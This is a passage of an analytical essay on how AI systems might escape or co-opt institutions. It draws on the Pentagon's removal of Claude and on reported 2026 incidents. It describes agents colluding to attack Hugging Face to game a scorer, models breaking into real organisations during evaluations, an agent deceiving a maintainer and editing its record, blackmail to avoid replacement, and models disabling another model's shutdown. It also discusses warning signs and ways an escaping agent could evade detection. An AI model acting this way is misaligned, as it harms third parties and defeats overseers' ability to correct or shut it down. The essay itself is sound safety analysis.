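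On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national-security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

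None of this obliged the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Lin said the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked, so Anthropic could win every remaining case and still have no military customers.

### Who predicted the cost best?

People close to the change made very different forecasts, and most of them had something to gain from being believed.

| Who | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| A source close to Palantir | Swapping models is simple | Palantir wanted to keep its customers, whichever model they used |
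| Pete Hegseth | "A seamless transition" within six months | He had given the order |
| Emil Michael, technology chief | Minimal disruption | He had led the failed negotiations and had to defend the result |
| An unnamed contractor | Months to recertify systems that ran on Claude | Contractors would have to do the work, and might be paid for it |
| Joe Saunders, chief executive of RunSafe Security | 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an old one | He sold to the government and had helped the military adopt chatbots |

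The contractor correctly predicted that the change would take months, but that forecast was too vague to be far wrong. Of those who gave a number, Hegseth was closest. The change took one or two months longer than he had allowed. Saunders was off by at least four months if his estimate applied to the whole change.

But Saunders was describing how long certification normally takes, and this change was unusual because the president had ordered it in public and the Pentagon fast-tracked it. The Pentagon hasn't explained how it moved so quickly. If officials saved time by shortening security reviews, the military accepted more risk, which the number of months doesn't measure.

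Michael's forecast is harder to judge, because it concerns how much work suffered. He said in September that the transition had "been great", that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and that Grok was much faster than both. His claims don't necessarily contradict the March complaints about Grok, since models change a lot in six months.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, where users couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their email, so switching back to Claude under the same restrictions might not have helped much. To find out how much losing Claude slowed work, the Pentagon would have had to measure how long typical tasks took before and after the change.

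### Expensive to remove, but not indispensable

The Pentagon's delay in removing Anthropic's AI is the best evidence that dependence protects an AI system. Hegseth called Anthropic a risk to national security, yet he ordered it to keep serving the military for up to six months, during a war. Staff who disliked the removal order were slow to carry it out, and the Pentagon missed its own deadline. If an AI system posed a real danger to the institution using it, the institution might not have seven months to remove it.

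Lin drew a different conclusion from the government's behaviour. Officials went on negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here". She thought this suggested that nobody really believed the company would sabotage its model. If so, the Pentagon allowed itself six months because it saw no emergency, and the delay is weak evidence of how fast it could have acted in one. The two explanations could both be partly true, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each one contributed.

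The outcome is the best counterevidence, because it shows that Claude was hard to remove but not indispensable. The Pentagon's leaders removed it in wartime and against the wishes of many users, even though it had recently been the only model of its kind on their classified networks.

The Pentagon had some advantages that other institutions would lack. Rival companies wanted the work, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. A public quarrel with a company also gives officials a stronger motive and a clearer moment to act than a gradual suspicion that they have delegated too much.

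The case provides even less evidence about an AI system that tries to stay, because Claude didn't hide files, mislead the people replacing it or appeal to its users. The dispute was over the vendor's power, and even that was limited. Unrebutted evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, change a deployed model or shut one down. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, so it couldn't have enforced them technically.

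The Washington court was more worried about future versions. It reasoned that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. A customer can limit that kind of influence by testing each new version before installing it, as the Pentagon did, provided its tests can detect problems.

The Pentagon also had leverage over Anthropic. Their agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but Hegseth had also forbidden every military contractor to do business with the company. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it in alarm. It still kept its two restrictions. In Emerson's terms, neither side could overcome the other's resistance, so they parted.

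### Several vendors as a safeguard

Michael said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. He wanted the military to have several.

By the end of July 2025 the Pentagon had signed similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. But as far as the public knew, Claude was still the only AI model on the classified networks in February 2026, so the other companies' models had to go through approval after the dispute had started.

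Suppose a ministry needs 12 months to certify a new model and then four months to rebuild its workflows. If it starts only when trouble begins, it will depend on the old model for another 16 months. If it has already certified a second model, it will need only four. If it already does a quarter of its work on the second model, rebuilding the rest will take about three months, and some of its staff will already know the new model's weaknesses. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the ministry gains most from certifying the second model early. To do this, it would have to pay for a second set of security reviews and a second contract every year, for a model it may never need.

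A second vendor helps less if it wants the same terms as the first. OpenAI initially accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. By July it was saying that its Pentagon contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As described, these limits are close to the two over which Anthropic lost its place. The contracts may differ in detail, and Michael has described Anthropic's terms as much broader, covering battlefield management and weapons development. Still, the Pentagon seems to have had more success changing suppliers than avoiding their conditions.

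Having several vendors may even increase an institution's reliance on AI in general, by making AI seem safer to rely on. One official told Vincent in September that staff could not bring him any product they hadn't run through AI at least once, because he wanted them to learn the skill. If enough managers do the same, the Pentagon will be able to drop any one vendor easily but will find it very hard to do without AI.

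### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI met a different kind of resistance when it withdrew GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Some users complained that the change had disrupted their work. Many others said they had lost a friend or someone to confide in. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within a week.

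These users had no authority over OpenAI and, in most cases, no workflow that would take months to rebuild. They could cancel their subscriptions and embarrass the company, and OpenAI could easily satisfy them because it still had the model. Pentagon staff had less freedom to protest because they couldn't take their work to another employer's classified network and open defiance could have ended their careers. They mostly complied slowly instead.

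OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Users' attachment to the model had kept it there for about six months. They protested again, but this time OpenAI didn't give in. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates how common attachment was, because people with free accounts could no longer choose the model. Still, OpenAI had far fewer customers to lose by then, and it had given its newer models a warmer manner that users could adjust.

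Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to protect itself. OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked, and in April 2025 had to withdraw an update that made it too flattering. People will defend a model they find pleasant, whether or not it has any goals. But a misaligned system with the goal of staying in use could also win defenders by being pleasant, without breaking any rules. Inside a ministry, it would gain most by charming the few people who decide which system to buy.

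### What would have made removal harder

The Pentagon would have had much more trouble if no other company had sold a comparable model. The government's treatment of Mythos, a later Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, suggests what happens in that case. In April, weeks after Trump had promised never to do business with Anthropic again, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos. News reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that by December Anthropic was offering a newer version to approved cybersecurity teams across the US public sector.

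According to Anthropic, some organisations in an earlier trial had found at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months. The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how many were serious or how many have been fixed. Lin's injunction had lifted the ban by April, so these agencies weren't defying an order. But they plainly found it harder to stay away from Anthropic when it had something they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

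Removal would also have been harder if Claude had been acting on its own authority. Kahn described the Claude of early 2026 as closer to a chatbot than an agent. It summarised information in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. When staff lost access, they read and searched more slowly. If Claude had instead been ordering spare parts, assigning aircraft and changing network settings under thousands of separate permissions, staff would have had to find every permission and work out which half-finished tasks to complete and which to cancel. Some deliveries would have stopped on the first day. An agent with that much access would also have had the means to resist removal. The military is moving towards using agents, and in July 2026 its instructors were teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build them.

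Finally, the Pentagon still had people who could do the work without Claude. Claude had been on its classified networks for less than two years, so the officials who went back to Excel had worked that way recently. They were slower, but they knew what a sensible answer looked like. An analyst who joins in 2030 may never have searched the data by hand outside an exercise, and may have no older colleague to ask.

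## What have AI systems done so far that resembles either route?

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is evidence more about institutions than about how AI systems behave. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed better evidence on behaviour: AI agents had acted against real organisations without permission during testing. These breaches resemble confrontation. Evidence of behaviour resembling co-option comes mostly from simulated offices and studies of chatbot users. In most of these cases, the system seems to have been trying to finish a task or raise a score, and any power it gained was a means to that end.

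### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. Some of their tasks were impossible because the flaw they had to use could not get them to the code. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, and soon they were sharing ideas for cheating.

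For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Two of the researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model.

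Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents had already worked out the hidden codes, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their codes and received full marks before the attack began. Early accounts, including a July report in Fortune (2026), had said the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

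The investigators had AI agents sort the reasons of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
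| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents interested in infrastructure and login details come closest to seeking power. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names cheating on tasks as a primary cause, but also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started collecting access that might be useful to the "collective". By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Such access is what Bales calls power-to, the capacity to do many things. Neither report describes an agent trying to influence what Hugging Face or OpenAI decided.

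The attack is also relevant to Karnofsky's assumption that many copies of an AI system would coordinate. Nobody had told these agents to cooperate, yet they divided up the work, and some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. The agents also developed rules for vetoing each other's plans, though they didn't always follow them. Unlike the copies of Claude that fought over incompatible jobs, these agents all stood to gain from a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI thinks the cooperation began with training that taught models to work in teams. Copies therefore seem able to coordinate on a large scale when they want the same thing, but the attack doesn't show whether they would want the same thing in a rebellion.

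Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join, but none alerted a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered doing so. The agents worried about automated checks but made little effort to hide from people, and they wrote out their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read. OpenAI says its monitoring software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

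The agents worked under unusual conditions. OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards it applies to products, and later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut the rate of such attacks in the same test more than a hundredfold. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A model that could report a task as impossible and stop might never have looked for help.

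### Breaches at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of the runs. In each of the six, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in what Anthropic had told it was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left internet access open.

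| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
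| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the details mostly support it, since every run stayed on the task of finding the hidden data. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to set up an email address so that it could publish the package. This is a small example of a system seeking resources only as a means to an end.

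The case of Opus 4.7 is more troubling because it kept going in all four of its runs, though in two it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. A system that knowingly continues beyond its permitted targets is disregarding permission, so this counts as confrontation. Only the newest of the three models stopped on its own, though Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

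AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that its agents could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs of one test, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

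That agent needed approval from a person in authority, which makes it the closest real case to an AI system manipulating an institution from outside. Had the maintainer agreed, the agent would have held real permission obtained by deceit. AISI again explains that the agent was trying to complete its task. In some runs, an error made the intended solution look impossible, but the agent also behaved this way in runs where it had what it needed. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

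METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Models that face replacement

In the breaches, AI agents attacked organisations from outside. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what models would do from a trusted position inside one, by giving 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the company has told the model to promote American interests, but a new executive wants to change direction and plans to replace the model at five o'clock that afternoon. The model also reads emails showing that the executive is having an affair.

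Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers varied the story, they found that either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. Models that faced neither generally behaved well. Some models used blackmail even when the story made clear that their replacement would share their goals, so protecting the company's original mission doesn't fully explain what they did. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

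The company had granted the model its access, as in co-option, but not the right to threaten anyone. The case resembles that of the officer whose promotion gives him the tanks for a coup. The result also fits the rule for when a system would choose confrontation, since the model was about to disappear and had nothing to lose. The threat had an institutional purpose because it was meant to make an executive reverse a decision.

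The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen. The researchers deliberately closed off gentler options and put evidence of the affair where the model would find it, so a model might have taken that evidence as a cue to use it. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in under 7% when it concluded it was being tested. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in actual use.

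Later models do far better. Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. Some of that improvement is probably real, because Anthropic changed how it trained the models. But the scenario is now famous, and models that recognise it may avoid blackmail because they know it is a test. Results from a new scenario that models don't recognise would be better evidence.

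*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would protect each other. The researchers gave seven models routine work that would lead to another model's shutdown, and told them only about their past dealings with that model. Some models made deliberate errors in their work, and others changed settings to disable the shutdown or copied the other model's weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown about 15% of the time when the other model had been uncooperative, and nearly always when it had been helpful.

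The goal of finishing the task can't explain this behavior, because the models were undermining the task. They may have learned a pattern of loyalty from human writing, which seldom approves of people who betray a helpful colleague. Whatever the cause, the finding matters for any institution that uses one AI system to audit another. An agency could miss its chance to remove a faulty claims system because the auditing model gave it a good report, even if neither system planned to gain power.

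### People who hand over their judgement

Co-option depends on people giving up decisions, and two studies from 2026 suggest that many do so without any pressure from the AI system. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude by how far each could undermine the user's judgement. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, and a severe risk of actions that didn't reflect the user's values in about one in 6,000. Some users asked Claude what to say to a partner and sent its answer word for word.

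These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 6,000 would mean nearly 17,000 a day. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations higher, which is a problem for developers who train models on what users like. Claude was mostly answering what people asked, and users gave it authority by seeking its verdicts, in some cases repeatedly.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports experiments that Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania, ran with more than 1,300 people. Participants solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot, but the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave the right answer. Compared with people who worked alone, participants were about 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate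 feedback made them better at rejecting bad advice.

A caseworker who checks an AI system's drafts is in a similar position, except that she seldom gets immediate feedback. But participants had little at stake in the online puzzles, and she may take more care when a disabled claimant's income is at stake. Neither study followed an institution over time, so they show how a person can lose control of a single decision, but not whether an agency would lose control of its policy.

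The closest institutional example is an accident. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug at Amazon Web Services decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed the access settings its staff had chosen. The agent was trying to fix the bug, and its permissions let it do great damage while doing so.

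### Hundreds of incidents on X

Most people who use AI agents work outside laboratories, and what happens to them is rarely recorded in a database. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looks for cases of scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, in conversations that users had posted on the social network X. All three researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that runs an observatory for loss-of-control incidents.

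Their software collected posts that matched search terms about AI and scheming and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. It then screened the posts, scored the evidence in each out of nine, kept those that scored five or more, and merged reports of the same event. This left 698 incidents from more than 183,000 transcripts between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one in 260. In one post, a Claude model lied to a Gemini model that was refusing to transcribe a video. In others, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost work they needed. These systems were trying to complete tasks their users had given them.

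The figure of 698 covers "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes open disobedience and concealment without any misaligned goal. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incident. They regard the behaviour as a precursor to something worse, but that is a forecast and can't be confirmed from the posts. Satyen K. Bordoloi, a technology columnist, complained that the report relied on its language rather than its data to make its case.

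The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first month and the last. Posts that discussed scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so greater interest in the subject probably doesn't account for the whole increase. If reporting grew in line with discussion, incidents themselves rose about 2.9-fold. But the number of people using agents also grew. OpenClaw, an agent that can manage files and messages on a user's own computer, became popular early in 2026. If three times as many people were using agents by March, the number of incidents per user might not have risen. To find out, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents performed each month, and only the vendors have most of that information.

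Other errors could make the count too high or too low. Users can fake screenshots, and a widely shared story may prompt others to post similar ones. The method also misses cases where the user isn't on X, doesn't post, or never notices that the system deceived them.

The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). That summary was written by AI and doesn't represent the OECD's official views. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their breaches in July, which may have made people quicker to report incidents involving their own agents.

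### Apes, agents and motives

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI warned about this kind of research, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", her trainers took it for a new compound word, though she may have been naming two things in view. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied the films and found that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers.

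Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI scheming repeats several of these mistakes. It relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and rarely states in advance what a theory of scheming would predict. Researchers also write that a model "wanted" or "schemed" when it may have been playing a role that the prompt suggested. Summerfield and colleagues ask for experiments that could distinguish scheming from imitation, and they don't claim that AI systems could never scheme.

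Some of the later evidence answers these objections. *Agentic Misalignment* did vary the threat and the conflict over goals, although its scenario still made the behaviour it found more likely. Nobody designed the 2026 tests to provoke attacks on Hugging Face or on a stranger's software project. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list similar criticisms of laboratory work and offer real-world monitoring as a partial remedy. The damage to the organisations that agents broke into was the same whether or not the agents had anything like a motive.

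The agents' mistake about the scorer is another reason to use words like "believe" and "want". OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the codes they already had, so someone who looked only at the actual rewards would have predicted that they would stop. The agents carried on because they had read that the scorer was stricter. Anyone who knew what they "believed" and "wanted" could have predicted this, and it's hard to see how to describe their behaviour as briefly without those words.

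The evidence for claims about deeper motives is weaker. Some agents wrote that helping their peers was altruistic, but models learn from human writing and may produce the word without anything like the feeling. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case played down plainly malicious behaviour. The teachers of Nim, a chimpanzee taught sign language, had a similar problem because they were fond of him and interpreted his signs themselves. It is therefore reasonable to say that the agents wanted information about the scorer, but not yet that they cared about each other.

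### Has any system sought institutional power?

In the real cases that developers and AISI have described, no AI system appears to have sought lasting influence over an institution's decisions. The agents at Hugging Face took control of servers but did not interfere with the company's policies. AISI's agent tried to get one approval from one maintainer. The blackmailing models tried to overturn an executive's decision, but the company was fictional and the researchers had arranged the threat.

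This is only partly reassuring, because a system that takes over servers to improve its score has still taken them over. The Hugging Face attack also weakened one reason for thinking that today's systems can't pursue long plans, namely that each agent's work ends with its task. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to another with a much larger budget, which directed hundreds of others. Agents kept trying to fool the scorer for days, even after the agent that first tried had ended. A goal of gaining influence could in principle be passed on in the same way.

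The record may also overrepresent breaches, since a breach leaves a victim and a log, while an AI system that slants a policy paper may leave neither. Even the breaches were easy to miss. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it didn't find them until July, after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for each other, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know what those messages meant. In a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

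Quiet influence is harder to detect because the system stays within its permissions. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish an agent that escapes and gathers resources from one that an institution deploys legitimately and that drifts beyond its intended role. They consider the second the more pressing problem because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have. This drift depends partly on people checking useful agents less, so an investigator would have to study the staff as well as the software. When their paper appeared in June, they knew of no confirmed loss of control of either kind.

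A count of known cases is a poor guide to which route is more common, because breaches are easier to detect than quiet influence. Anthropic could search its records for internet access because a connection is either there or not, but to recognize a slanted policy paper, somebody would need to know what an honest version would have contained. Suppose people notice half of all breaches but only one in 100 cases of quiet influence. Ten known breaches would then suggest about 20 in total. If there were 100 cases of quiet influence, there would be a more than one-in-three chance that nobody had noticed any of them. A lack of known examples would therefore be consistent with either 100 cases or none.

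## Which warning signs would each route produce?

Confrontation would leave rare signs that are hard to explain away, such as an unauthorised copy of the AI system on a rented server. Co-option would leave signs that almost anyone could find, such as a contract that grows every year, but a useful and harmless system would leave most of them too. An institution would therefore usually have to test deliberately for growing dependence in order to recognise it.

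RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on the best warning signs. There is also no completed case to learn from. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out that loss of control is fully observable only after it has happened, when nobody can reliably contain the system or shut it down.

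### The escaped agent and the trusted system

Bollinger and colleagues made one of the more detailed attempts to list warning signs for both routes. They asked whether people outside AI companies could detect a loss of control from public or partly public information, such as company filings, internet records and conversations users post online. Over twelve weeks, they reviewed research in four fields and interviewed 14 practitioners, including security engineers, human rights investigators and specialists in nuclear non-proliferation. They then wrote two profiles of an uncontrolled AI system. Both use the Diamond Model, a template that security analysts use to describe an attacker, its abilities, the infrastructure it uses and its victims.

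One profile, the "power-seeking agent", closely matches confrontation. In the accompanying story, an agent at a leading AI developer expects its next evaluation to end in modification or shutdown. Over several weeks, it files legitimate-looking requests for computing power and uses stolen login details to copy its weights to outside servers. It later pays for more computing power with cryptocurrency it earned by reporting security flaws. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere.

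The other profile, "institutional compromise", is close to co-option without intent. A defence ministry hurriedly gives an AI system control over supplies. The system pursues its efficiency targets, reroutes deliveries according to its own assessment of threats, and offers explanations that satisfy a quick check but hide how much it is deciding. After six months, staff can't easily override it without disrupting operations. They discover the problem only when frontline troops run short of supplies during fighting.

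Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that such systems might leave, and rate how easily an analyst could find each one and how much the analyst could learn from it. One interviewee favoured looking for a power-seeking agent by watching internet traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models, calling this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." An agent that relies on one of those models has to send its reasoning through the company's servers. Huge numbers of ordinary programmers use the same servers, so only traffic of unusual size or timing would stand out. An agent that ran a smaller model on its own hardware would be almost invisible from outside.

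The interviewees also disagreed about whether anyone can tell an AI agent from a person. One agent was plainly not human because it worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, but a more careful agent could pause overnight. Three interviewees preferred to look at what the agent produces. A human intruder does the minimum, whereas an AI agent might disguise a whole program when hiding one function would do, or use the skills of a state intelligence service for something trivial. Another interviewee thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, and a security engineer said of years of trying to flag odd behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that".

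Bollinger and colleagues call their frameworks exploratory and stress that nobody has validated them against a real loss of control. Their ratings rest on a few interviews, and only three people assessed the behavioural signs. The breaches that AI developers disclosed in the following weeks offer a partial test. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that agents took over four and a half days, or more than 160 an hour. The agents used a previously unknown security flaw, mainly to find out how a test was scored. The interviewees had described this mismatch between skill and purpose. This is only one case, though, and the agents weren't trying to escape or take charge of anything.

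### Nine signs compared

Nobody has watched either route from beginning to end, so the timings in this table are estimates.

| Route | Sign | Who can see it | How early it appears | What harmless cause could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-option | The contract widens step by step | Purchasing staff, auditors, sometimes the public | Often at the first renewal | The system works well |
| Co-option | Spending drifts from stated aims | Finance staff, auditors, legislators | After a budget cycle or two | Prices or priorities changed |
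| Co-option | Staff override the system less often | Managers, if they keep a log | Within months | The system improved |
| Co-option | Staff can no longer do the task | Nobody, until someone works unaided | After years | Managers chose to retrain them for other work |
| Co-option | Removal cost rises | Managers who measure it | After years | The system does more useful work |
| Confrontation | Unexplained computing use | Cloud companies, the vendor, IT staff | During preparation | A bug or a forgotten job |
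| Confrontation | Unauthorised copies or connections | Cloud companies, network security staff | Just before or after an escape | An engineer's undocumented backup |
| Confrontation | Unexplained funds | Banks and payment companies | Once the system pays its own bills | Fraud by a person, or a bookkeeping error |
| Confrontation | Unsanctioned access | Security staff at the target | Sometimes only hours before harm | Wrong permissions, or a human intruder |

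A contract's scope can grow a great deal without anyone deciding that it should. A ministry's logistics system might only recommend orders in its first year, place orders of up to £10,000 in its second, and place orders of up to £1 million by its fourth. If the ministry requires a full review only when a contract doubles in value, a series of smaller increases will never trigger one. An auditor who reads all the amendments together will see the pattern, but the official who signs each one may not.

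Spending can drift in a similar way. A ministry may have a policy of buying from at least three suppliers, while its AI system sends 80% of the orders to one of them because that firm delivers fastest. Bollinger and colleagues point out that procurement and budget records often go back decades, so analysts could check whether spending shifted after an institution adopted an AI system. They rate these records as easy to obtain but only moderately informative. They add that managers may also start saying "AI-driven" instead of "AI-assisted".

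Falling override rates are an early warning sign, but they don't measure how carefully people review the AI's decisions. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports from an active conflict that officers took as little as 20 seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system, mostly to confirm one demographic detail. An army could accurately record even those approvals as human decisions.

The signs of confrontation can be faint. An agent that wrote 5 million tokens (fragments of text) a day would cost about $75 a day at the prices Bollinger and colleagues used, too little for a bank to notice. One proposed sign is a repaired security flaw, because an agent that breaks into a computer may fix the flaw it exploited so that other intruders can't get in. Human hackers have sometimes done the same to exclude rivals, although Bollinger and colleagues think the behavior has no direct human equivalent.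 Someone who found such a repair would therefore know that an intruder had been there, but not whether it was an AI or a human.

### The arithmetic of a low override rate

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a problem exists, given that a warning sign has appeared. It requires three numbers: how common the problem is, how often the sign appears when the problem is present, and how often the sign appears when it is absent.

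P(problem | sign) = P(sign | problem) × P(problem) ÷ [P(sign | problem) × P(problem) + P(sign | healthy) × P(healthy)]

Suppose 1% of AI deployments are compromised, meaning that the system rather than the staff decides what happens. Suppose also that staff rarely override the system in 90% of compromised deployments and in 60% of healthy ones, because good systems seldom need correcting. Out of 10,000 deployments, 90 of the 100 compromised ones and 5,940 of the 9,900 healthy ones would have a low override rate. If an auditor finds a low override rate, the probability that the deployment is compromised therefore rises only from 1% to about 1.5% (90 out of 6,030).

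Now suppose that 1% of deployments contain a hostile system, and that investigators would find unauthorised copies in 30% of hostile cases and 0.1% of healthy ones. Among 10,000 deployments, they would find copies in 30 hostile cases and about ten healthy ones, so finding a copy raises the probability that a system is hostile from 1% to about 75%. All these figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumed share of hostile deployments. If only one deployment in 10,000 were hostile, the same discovery would raise the probability to about 3%.

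The override rate is more useful than a security scan for ruling a problem out. If staff often override the system, the probability of compromise falls from 1% to about 0.25%, because frequent overrides occur in only ten of the 100 compromised deployments. If a scan finds no unauthorised copies, the probability of a hostile system falls only to 0.7%, because 70 of the 100 hostile systems would have left none to find.

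An auditor can't make up for weak signs just by collecting many of them, because the signs won't be independent of each other. When a ministry adopts a good logistics system, overrides fall, the contract expands and planners move to other jobs, all for the same innocent reason. Even if the signs were independent, she would need about 14 as weak as a low override rate to reach 75%. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* describes a similar gap in research on AI behaviour, where earlier studies have not settled which combination of signs would distinguish a system approaching loss of control from one that fails in isolated tests.

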